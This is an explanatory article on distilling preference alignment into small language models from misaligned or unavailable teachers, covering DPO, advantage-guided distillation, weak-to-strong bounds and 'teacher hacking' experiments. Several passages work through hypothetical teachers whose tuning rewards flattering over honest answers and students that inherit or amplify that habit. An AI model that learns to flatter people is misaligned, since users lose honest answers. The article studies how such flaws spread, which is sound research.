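# Distilling alignment from a misaligned or missing teacher: what limits the student's gains

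## How a small model learns preferences from a larger one

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. That alone does not make its answers helpful or safe, so developers train it further to give answers that people prefer, a step they call alignment. Alignment works well on large models but tends to work less well on small ones, which cost less to run. A common remedy is distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) on the output of a large model that already behaves as they want (the teacher). If the teacher behaves badly or is unavailable, the student's alignment may suffer, and researchers have only begun to measure how much.

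Developers use a teacher because training a small model directly on preferences often achieves little. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied a standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to models of three sizes and measured how each model's score changed on MT-Bench, which rates chat quality out of ten. Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gained 0.34 points, Danube2-1.8B gained 0.07, and Danube3-500M, the smallest, lost 0.02.

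### From copying answers to comparing them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage after the initial training on raw text, adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers to a set of prompts more probable. It does this by reducing a number called the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the good answer.

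Distillation adds the teacher's probabilities. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for an answer, *p*<sub>S</sub> for the student's probabilities and *p*<sub>T</sub> for the teacher's. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{distil}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[-\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and α sets its weight. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.18, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of numbers match. (Gao and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign in front of both terms. That is a slip, since it would reward the student for moving away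 from the teacher, and their later formulas have the sign right.)

This loss contains no information about which of two answers is better. Developers supply that information by collecting preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. The older method uses these pairs to train a reward model, which tends to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference model, because without it, the model can drift into text that scores well but reads badly.

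DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward, the model that best trades score against penalty has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β (the weight of the penalty), and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the trained model's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers to one prompt. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs themselves, with *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one:

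$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_S(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_S(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to about 0.66 with β at 0.05, the value Gao and colleagues used for their teachers. A low β therefore lets the model move far from the reference before the pressure to change weakens. The loss also depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

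The reference model in DPO is normally a frozen copy of the student, taken after supervised fine-tuning. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes this as the typical choice. The reference model is easy to confuse with the teacher, but the DPO formula doesn't include a teacher. Any influence a teacher has on a student trained this way comes through the preference pairs.

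### What the teacher supplies

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a supervising model: supplying an answer, predicting a distribution over the next token, and judging a response.

Answers are the easiest to obtain, because the student needs only text. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, fine-tuned students on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming prompts, keeping only solutions that passed automatic tests. However, a written answer does not show which alternatives the teacher nearly chose, or how to continue after a mistake the teacher never made. On-policy distillation addresses the second problem by having the teacher respond to text that the student wrote. Distillation on the teacher's own text, or on any fixed collection, is off-policy.

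Token probabilities give the student more information than text does. In the example above, they give it the teacher's weighting of all three tokens instead of a single token. But somebody must run the teacher over every training text and store the results (Gao and colleagues kept the top 50 probabilities at each position). The usual methods also need the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. *CTPD* (2026) describes a way around this by matching stretches of text that the two models split into different tokens.

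The teacher can judge answers it did not write, typically by picking the better of two. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* that a ranking alone doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. The label is the same whether the worse answer lacks a little detail or is dangerous. Their method trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to whole rankings of several answers.

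Cai and colleagues describe a common recipe that marks the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The teacher doesn't judge the answers, and the recipe simply assumes that the teacher's are better. Automatic tests can check that assumption for computer code, but open-ended conversation has no such check, so the recipe would label a teacher's bad habits as good. The rejected answers also affect how well the student performs. For a 14-billion-parameter student, Cai and colleagues kept the teacher's answers fixed but replaced failed attempts by a model of the student's size with those of a one-billion-parameter model. The student's success rate on code rose from 59.73% to 63.28%.

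### Measuring the gain

Alignment gain is the student's score on a stated measure of preferred behaviour after training, minus its score before. Whether training shows a gain can depend on which starting score is used. DPO raised Danube2-1.8B's MT-Bench score from 3.80 to 3.87, but plain fine-tuning on the same dataset raised it to 3.97. DPO's result is therefore a small gain measured from the original model, but a loss of 0.10 measured from the fine-tuned one.

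MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including roleplay and mathematics. A strong language model scores every answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), compares the tested model with a baseline model. Both answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates which answer is better. The result is a win rate, which is 50% for a model compared with itself. Gao and colleagues replaced the standard baseline with students trained by their own method to avoid handicapping small models, so their win rates cannot be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

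Both tests mostly reward answers that look helpful and well made to another model. None of MT-Bench's eight categories concerns harmful requests, so a student could score well on it and still have a harmful trait. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. But when it compared two very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Length also affects the verdicts. Dubois and colleagues raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking for detailed answers instead of concise ones, and their corrected version of the test narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

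*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to favour students trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that the effect is larger when the student is small. Gao and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this bias by using Mistral and LLaMA teachers with GPT-4 judges. Judges also differ in how generously they score. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores at the default setting to these differences, so scores from papers that use different judges are not comparable.

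An MT-Bench score averages 160 marks, so the Danube models' changes of 0.07 and −0.02 amount to a gain of about 11 points in total and a loss of about three. A judge could produce the loss by giving a single answer a 4 instead of a 7. Mistral-7B's gain of 0.34 comes to roughly 54 points. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) checked how often the main tests could confidently tell leading chat models apart. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Those were strong models with scores bunched near the top of the scale, and small models probably spread out more, but the versions of one small model before and after DPO are very close to each other. The safest reading is that DPO had no effect detectable by MT-Bench on either Danube model.

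Other tests might have detected an effect. When Gu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, its MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.87. The same training raised its win rate from 37.55% to 57.43% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts also scored by a judge model.

Model size does not fully explain how much a student gains. Gao and colleagues say limited capacity is the likely reason for the weak effect on small models, but their fuller results do not consistently follow size. On the dataset behind the Danube figures, DPO improved the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by 0.03 points and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B by 0.11. On a second dataset, LLaMA-2 gained 0.25. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same data on eight models and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks, most of them tests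 of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. OLMo-2-1B rose from 33.29 to 37.63, a larger gain than Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 50.09 to 53.96, while SmolLM2-1.7B rose only from 34.04 to 35.31. With a different preference dataset, OLMo's gain fell to 1.70. These benchmarks measure chat quality poorly, so they do not overturn the Danube result, but they show that data and model family can matter as much as size. A student's small gain is therefore weak evidence of a bad teacher.

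### Misaligned teachers and missing ones

A teacher can be misaligned in several ways. An untuned teacher, for example, has had no preference training. It may be knowledgeable and fluent, but its probabilities are a weak guide to which of two fluent answers people would choose. The main risk is that the student learns less than it could.

A systematically wrong teacher does rank answers, but it errs in a consistent direction, so more data from the same teacher will not average out the error. Gu and colleagues give a mild example. A model may assign a higher probability to "pros and cons" than to "cons and pros" because the first phrase is more common, although the two mean the same, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities may inherit the distortion. Existing preference data may already contain many errors, consistent or otherwise. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent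 reward model agreed with the marked preference in only 70–80% of pairs in four widely used datasets, though some of the disagreements are near-ties and some may be the reward model's own mistakes.

A teacher can carry a harmful trait even if its general behaviour is excellent. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models produced stereotypes at a higher rate on harmless prompts (10.50% against 4.91%) but leaked far less under one privacy attack (49.70% against 96.53%). A single alignment score would hide the fact that these results point in opposite directions. The comparison alone does not prove that the stereotypes came from the teacher, since distillation could have weakened earlier safety training.

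Teachers can also be unavailable. Sometimes no suitable one exists, for instance in a language or speciality where nobody has aligned a strong model. Song and Zheng describe methods for such cases in which the student acts as its own teacher, with a worked solution or feedback added to its prompt. Sometimes a good teacher exists, but its licence or terms of service forbid using its output to train another model. Sometimes the owner allows access but hides the signals a method needs. *SODA* (2026) notes that methods that use a teacher's token probabilities cannot work with a commercial service that returns only text. Such a service can still supply answers and judgements, so whether a teacher is available depends partly on the method. Gao and colleagues propose a method that compares the teacher's probabilities before and after its own preference training, which cannot be done if a company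 releases only the finished model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in Appendix G, writing that if well-aligned teachers are inaccessible or misaligned, "the performance gains of the student models may be limited". They did not test a deliberately misaligned teacher. The closest they came was replacing the preference-trained teacher with one fine-tuned only on the preferred answers, a mild version of the untuned case. A teacher whose preferences ran opposite to people's could even make the student worse, and only the fine-tuning term in the distillation loss, which uses known good answers, would counteract this.

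## What theory says about learning from a flawed teacher

The KL term in the distillation loss is smallest when the student matches its teacher exactly, whether or not the teacher is right. A student that did this would repeat the teacher's mistakes along with its good answers, and its alignment gain would equal the teacher's score minus the student's starting score. For example, a student that starts at 4 on a ten-point measure would gain 2 points by copying a teacher at 6 and lose 1 point by copying a teacher at 3.

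The other common forms of distillation have the same optimum, a student that matches the teacher. When a student is trained on the teacher's written answers, it is fitted to samples from the teacher's distribution, and with enough samples the best fit is that distribution. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>S</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>T</sub>), which is also zero only when the two distributions are equal.

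A very small student may never get near that optimum, in which case it avoids the teacher's flaws only because it learns so little from the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) describes small models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Distillation reduced the divergence between student and teacher in all 30 pairs of models, by more than half on average. But a network with only a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

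### Ways past the ceiling

The ceiling holds only if the student learns from nothing else. The distillation loss also has its fine-tuning term. Let *q* be the distribution of the next token in the known good answers. For a student flexible enough to fit anything, the two terms together reach their minimum at

$$p_S=\frac{q+\alpha\,p_T}{1+\alpha}$$

Suppose a flattering phrase comes next in 10% of the good answers, but the teacher gives it a probability of 50%. If the teacher's weight α is 1, the student settles at 30%. It settles at 43% if α is 5, and at 17% if α is 0.2. (Gao and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 5 for a version of this loss that also covers rejected answers, and 0.2 gave the best validation score.) Training on good answers reduces the error the student learns from the teacher, but more data cannot remove it because the teacher's weight in the loss stays fixed.

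*I-SDPO* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that acts as its own teacher with extra information in its prompt. The student's error cannot fall below a certain level as long as the teacher's mismatch with the true reward and the weight on the teacher both persist. A biased teacher can still be very useful early in training, because a weak student succeeds too rarely to learn from rewards alone. It can hold the student back later, so it makes sense to reduce the teacher's weight as the student improves.

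A student can also be better than its teacher partway through training. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) points out that most theory describes the student that minimises the loss, not how the student changes during training. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) tracks those changes in two students learning household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. In one task, the student had to heat an apple. By the fifteenth update, its probability of going to the microwave had risen from less than 0.0001 to 0.87. The teacher gave the correct next command, "heat apple", a probability of only 0.076, but the student learned this flaw more slowly than it learned to go to the microwave. Its probability for "heat apple" had fallen only from 0.82 to 0.58, so it completed the task.

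At their best, both students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, compared with 16.0% and 4.7% for the teachers. If training continues, the teacher's flaws can lead the student away from the true target even as it moves closer to the teacher. Researchers call this teacher hacking. To stop at the right moment, a developer needs a measure of success that does not come from the teacher. A text game provides one, since the game records whether an apple has been heated, but preference training often has only another model's judgment.

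### Random errors and systematic errors

Some of a teacher's errors disappear in training, even without good data to correct them. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Each person's label records only A or B, so a student that learns from a few labels gets a noisy estimate of that percentage. *A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon et al., 2021) shows that a teacher that supplies the true probability, 0.7, reduces this noise and so improves the student. Real teachers supply approximate probabilities, which reduce the noise but introduce bias.

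Suppose 70% of people would choose a given answer, and we estimate that share from human labels or from a teacher. One person's label has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and averaging *n* labels divides that error by *n*. A teacher that gives 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01, so it takes 21 human labels on the same question to match it. A teacher that gives 0.4 gets the majority wrong and has a squared error of 0.09, which three labels are enough to beat. A mildly biased teacher therefore helps when human labels are scarce but becomes a handicap as more are collected.

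*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) explains that the limit Menon and colleagues place on the student's error depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. The best teacher in this sense is therefore not always the one that picks the right answer most often. A teacher that gives answer A a probability of 0.99 correctly identifies the answer the majority prefers, but its squared error is 0.084, almost as large as that of the teacher that gets the majority wrong. A developer who chooses a teacher by its accuracy on preference pairs would miss this error.

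A teacher's errors tend to cancel in the student when they vary from one occasion to the next. *Distillation of Discrete Diffusion by Exact Conditional Distribution Matching* (2025) proves this for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. The teacher's prediction changes with the noise in its input. The student that minimizes squared error learns the average of those predictions, and its error cannot exceed the teacher's.

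Sometimes a developer can turn a systematic error into a random one. For example, when GPT-4 compares two answers, its verdict can depend on their order. If the order is shuffled, a preference for the first answer favours good and bad answers equally often, so it averages out over many pairs. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because that preference favours the same answer in either order.

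The jet models show both effects. Students picked up mistakes specific to their own teacher, although distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. On the jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that a teacher's systematic error can persist in its student. They study kernel ridge regression, a curve-fitting method in which a penalty pulls the teacher's predictions towards zero. They construct problems on which a student that copies such a teacher keeps an error above a fixed level, however many examples the teacher has learned from and however well the developer tunes the student.

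They also give a remedy, in which the teacher estimates the student's errors instead of supplying answers. Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher underestimates every quantity by 20%. A student that copies the teacher learns 8. With the remedy, the student starts at 0, which is 10 too low according to the labelled data. The teacher estimates this gap as 8, so the student moves to 8. The teacher then estimates the remaining gap of 2 as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, then to 9.92, and so on towards 10. On the same problems where copying fails, this method's error falls to zero at the fastest rate any method can achieve. In one typical case, eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter.

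This remedy would be hard to apply to a chat model because it needs correct labels and a teacher that is refitted to the student's errors in every round. It also works only if the teacher's corrections point roughly the right way. If the teacher in the example gave −8 for a gap of 10, the student would move to −8, then to about −22, and would get worse with every step. A teacher that has learned to prefer flattery is closer to this case than to shrinkage, because it would treat honesty as an error to correct.

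### What the advantage passes on

Gao and colleagues' main method teaches the student the difference that preference training made to the teacher. The derivation comes from *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) and applies the reasoning behind DPO to one token at a time. Write *s* for the prompt plus the text so far, and *a* for a candidate next token. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward a model can expect if it chooses *a* and then continues as well as possible, less the penalties for later departures from the untuned teacher. Preference training looks for the probabilities *p* that add up to one and maximise

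$$\sum_a p(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the tuned teacher:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)=p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

*V*(*s*) is a kind of average of *Q* over the possible tokens, with extra weight on the best ones. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the advantage, which is how much better a token is than that average:

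$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s)}$$

The derivation works for any reward, including one that people would reject. If the teacher learned from badly labelled pairs, the formula gives the exact advantage under the mistaken reward. The derivation also assumes that preference training found the true optimum, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their teachers for two passes through a modest dataset.

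To use the advantage, the student first writes an answer *ŷ* to each prompt. Both versions of the teacher then assign probabilities to the possible tokens at each position in that answer. The student minimises

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\sum_a p_S(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s_t)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s_t)}$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. The second is smallest when the student favours tokens with a high advantage, and γ sets its weight (β only rescales the advantage, so γ absorbs it). The gradient of the second term is

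$$-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_S}\!\left[\nabla\log p_S(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s_t)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s_t)}\right]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes a token's probability up when the log ratio is positive and down when it is negative. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the net effect depends on how each token's log ratio compares with the student's average log ratio.

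Suppose three tokens could come next, one beginning an honest answer, one a flattering answer and one an evasive answer. The table compares a teacher that preference training improved with one that it damaged.

| Token | Untuned | Well tuned | Log ratio | Badly tuned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
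| Evasive | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.15 | −0.29 |

Bad tuning reverses the direction of the push on "honest" and "flattering" and leaves the push on "evasive" unchanged. If the student starts with the same probabilities as the untuned teacher, the well-tuned teacher's first push is 0.22 for honest, −0.18 for flattering and −0.04 for evasive, while the badly tuned teacher's is −0.14, 0.18 and −0.04. These are changes to the raw scores behind the probabilities, before multiplying by γ and the step size. The signal is about as strong from either teacher, so you can't identify the bad teacher from its strength. If tuning changed nothing, every log ratio would be zero and the student would learn only from the fine-tuning term.

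Training on the advantage term alone pushes the student to give all its probability to the token with the highest log ratio, whereas the KL term in ordinary distillation pushes it only to match the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the badly tuned teacher's advantage would therefore end up flattering every time, even though the teacher flatters only half the time.

The fine-tuning term can prevent this if γ is small enough. Suppose the good answers always begin with the honest token and both terms apply to this one choice. With the badly tuned teacher, the student does best by being honest every time when γ is below about 1.15, 58% of the time when γ is 2, and only 38% of the time when γ is 3. Gao and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 and found that a reward model's score for the student rose until γ reached 3, then fell. Their teachers were well aligned, so a setting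 that works well with a good teacher could let a bad one override the good answers.

The advantage also leaves out anything that preference training did not change. If the teacher flattered people equally often before and after tuning, the log ratio is zero, and training on the advantage neither instills the habit nor corrects it, whereas ordinary distillation would copy it. The strongest version of Gao and colleagues' method begins with ordinary distillation from the tuned teacher and then adds the advantage, so its student could acquire the habit in the first stage.

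Distillation can also lose some of the changes that preference training made to the teacher. Gao and colleagues score only the tuned teacher's top 50 tokens, so a token that tuning pushed out of that list gets no negative score, even if tuning suppressed it strongly.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, connect the two approaches. They show that on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability over a reference model's, with an equally weighted penalty for leaving the reference. If a factor λ multiplies the reward, the best student satisfies, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

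$$\log p_S=\log p_T+(\lambda-1)\,(\log p_T-\log p_{\text{ref}})$$

At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher. Above 1 it moves further in the direction the teacher's training took. On mathematics and code, values above 1 consistently beat ordinary on-policy distillation and sometimes produced students better than their teachers. In the three-token example, with the untuned teacher as the reference, λ = 2 raises the honest token's probability from 0.70 to 0.84 when the teacher is well tuned, and the flattering token's from 0.50 to 0.70 when it is badly tuned. Because the method amplifies bad tuning as well as good, it is riskier than copying when nobody has checked what the teacher's tuning did.

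### The weak-to-strong bound

Strong models sometimes outperform the weaker models that label their training data, even when they never see a correct label. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions this must happen, and by how much. Let *E* be a model's average squared distance from the true values, and let the misfit *M* be the average squared distance between the trained student and its teacher. Then

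$$E_{\text{student}}\le E_{\text{teacher}}-M$$

The student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher.

The proof is geometric. The functions the student could learn form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The truth lies inside the region and the teacher lies outside. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. From there, the student could move straight towards the truth without leaving the region, but this cannot bring it closer to the teacher. The angle at the student between the truth and the teacher must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth, which is the bound.

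Suppose two prompts ask the same thing in different words, and the right score for a certain answer is 6 in both cases. The teacher gives 8 and 5, an average squared error of 2.5. The student represents the two prompts identically, so it must give them the same score, and its closest fit to the teacher is 6.5 for both. Its misfit, the average squared gap between its scores and the teacher's, is 2.25. Its own error is 0.25, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. Now suppose the teacher gives 8 both times because it overrates flattering answers. The student can match those scores with zero misfit, so its error is the same as the teacher's and the bound guarantees no improvement.

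The student improved in the first case because it couldn't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. Many of the biases that matter in alignment, such as a preference for flattery, length or confidence, are simple and consistent, so a language model can reproduce them easily. The bound requires no assumption about the teacher, so it holds even for a harmful one, but it no longer guarantees a gain when the student can copy the teacher's harmful behavior.

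Its conditions also fit preference training poorly. The first is that the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues relax this to a student that can get within a small error ε of the truth, but doing so adds a term that grows with √ε, so even an ε of 0.01 adds on the order of 0.1. For a small student with a large teacher, the condition may fail badly. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in a simulation, giving a two-layer network an eight-layer teacher, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost compared with the teacher. A small student could therefore disagree with its teacher either because it has corrected a mistake or because it can't match the teacher, and we can't tell which from the misfit alone.

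The smaller network can be the stronger model, however. When Charikar and colleagues gave both networks much less data to learn representations from, the smaller one learned the better representation and served as the strong model. A small student with good pretraining in some speciality might likewise correct a larger teacher there. According to *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026), the student does better overall only if its lead on the inputs where it beats the teacher outweighs its deficit on the rest.

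The second condition, convexity, holds when developers train only the last layer of a network to predict a number. Preference training usually changes many layers, and a single network generally cannot produce the average of the predictions of two networks of its size. Charikar and colleagues saw the same general pattern in some experiments without convexity but have no proof for that case.

The third condition concerns the loss. The original theorem uses squared error, and *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to the KL divergence. The extension requires the student's probabilities to be the first argument of the divergence, as in on-policy distillation, whereas ordinary distillation puts the teacher's first. The theorem also averages over a fixed set of inputs, but in on-policy distillation the inputs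 change as the student does. DPO and the advantage loss do not minimise a distance to the teacher, so neither version covers them.

To avoid the convexity problem, Mulgund and Pabbaraju average the outputs of *k* separate final layers, which adds an error term proportional to √(*c*/*k*) for a task with *c* classes. They used 100 layers. For a language model, each token is a class, and there are tens of thousands of them. With 32,000 tokens and 100 layers, √(*c*/*k*) is about 18, which is more than the average loss of a model that guesses at random (about 10.4). The guarantee would be of little use unless the constant multiplying this term is very small.

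Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum over all possible data. Training on *n* examples adds an error term to the bound that is inversely proportional to the fourth root of *n*, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

In Charikar and colleagues' simulations and their tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain matched the misfit closely. The match was looser in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests on language and images. On four language datasets, the student always had a lower loss than its teacher, and students with a larger misfit did better, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to the first condition, since even students trained on correct labels kept a noticeable error. They left out a fifth dataset, the only one made up of human preferences between answers, because no model seemed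 to beat random guessing on it in earlier experiments.

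## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

In the theorems in the previous section, a student's error is defined relative to a known correct answer, which developers who train chat models don't have. These developers can measure how closely the student matches the teacher, but a closer match may mean that the student has learned something useful or that it has copied a mistake. To tell these apart, researchers treat the output of some model or formula as correct, give the student a teacher that reproduces it imperfectly, and measure how far the student is from both the teacher and the correct output.

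Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, mathematically analyze a simple case with three small neural networks. One network defines the truth. The teacher has the same design but lacks one hidden factor that affects the true answers, and the student learns to imitate the teacher. Hara and Hino prove that the strength of the missing factor affects neither the student's training nor its distance from the teacher, because the factor never appears in the teacher's outputs. But the student's distance from the truth rises steadily with that strength.

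For the most complex truth studied, the formulas imply that a missing factor of strength 0.15 adds at least 0.23 to the student's true error. That is a large increase, given that a student far too small to imitate the teacher well has an imitation error of about 0.34. A developer who measured only imitation error would see the same curve with or without the missing factor.

Measuring both distances also helps locate the cause of a failure. If the student is close to the teacher but far from the truth, the error comes from the teacher. If the student is far from both, it may be too small.

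### Teacher hacking

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. Their oracle, whose answers are defined as correct, was Flan-T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters. The prompts came from real datasets for summarising, translating from English to German, and following written instructions.

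Training had two stages. For summarising, the oracle first answered 25,000 prompts, and both the teacher and the student learned from those answers. This made the teacher an imperfect approximation of the oracle and gave the student a reasonable start. The student then learned from the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 prompts, without further contact with the oracle. The other two tasks used more prompts at both stages. Training ran for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data, which is far more than usual. Throughout, Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts not used in training.

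In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student to summarise. The teacher wrote one answer to each prompt before training began, and the student saw the same answers in every epoch. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell to a minimum and then rose, a pattern called teacher hacking. On the other two tasks, the distance from the oracle also rose while the distance from the teacher fell or levelled off. Changing the loss from the forward KL divergence to the reverse, or to a symmetric divergence related to both, did not change the pattern.

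Teacher hacking resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones. On prompts kept out of training, an overfitted student moves away from its teacher, while a student that hacks its teacher moves closer to it and still gets worse. The distinction is not always clear. When the 800-million-parameter teacher trained the smallest student, the student's distance from the teacher rose slightly, which Tiapkin and colleagues call ordinary overfitting. When the 250-million-parameter teacher trained the same student, the distance levelled off. They count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance to fall.

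Several changes to the training data reduced the problem or removed it, even though the teacher stayed the same.

| Change to training | Student's distance from the oracle |
|---|---|
| One to three epochs on fixed answers | Stable |
| New answers in every epoch, from the teacher or the student | Kept falling |
| Half the batches newly written by the student | No teacher hacking |
| A tenth of the batches newly written by the student | Levelled off instead of rising |
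| Two or three stored answers per prompt instead of one | Improved |
| Fewer prompts, with more answers to each | Worse, except in translation |

The decline therefore required both a flawed teacher and many repetitions of the same text. Most of the remedies in the table are also standard remedies for overfitting, which suggests that teacher hacking is simply a kind of overfitting that does not show up in the student's distance from the teacher. A student that memorises particular answers from its teacher may stay close to the teacher while drifting away from the oracle. Many developers train for only a few epochs, so they may never encounter the problem.

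Even with new answers, training still moves the student towards the teacher, including the teacher's errors. This helped in these experiments because the students started further from the truth than their teachers. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that a student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher can instead move away from the truth. New answers would not protect a small model with good preferences from a larger but badly aligned teacher.

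A developer without an oracle may still get a warning of teacher hacking from the student's distance from the teacher. When the answers were new in every epoch, this distance followed a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the training time cut it by about the same proportion. When the answers were fixed, the curve departed from that line, which coincided with teacher hacking. Ordinary overfitting would also bend the curve, so a bend indicates a problem without identifying its cause.

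### When the student leads the teacher astray

Training on text that the student writes can also fail by making the student's answers get stuck in loops. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found this when they studied on-policy distillation on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Loops became more common as training went on, and on a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it.

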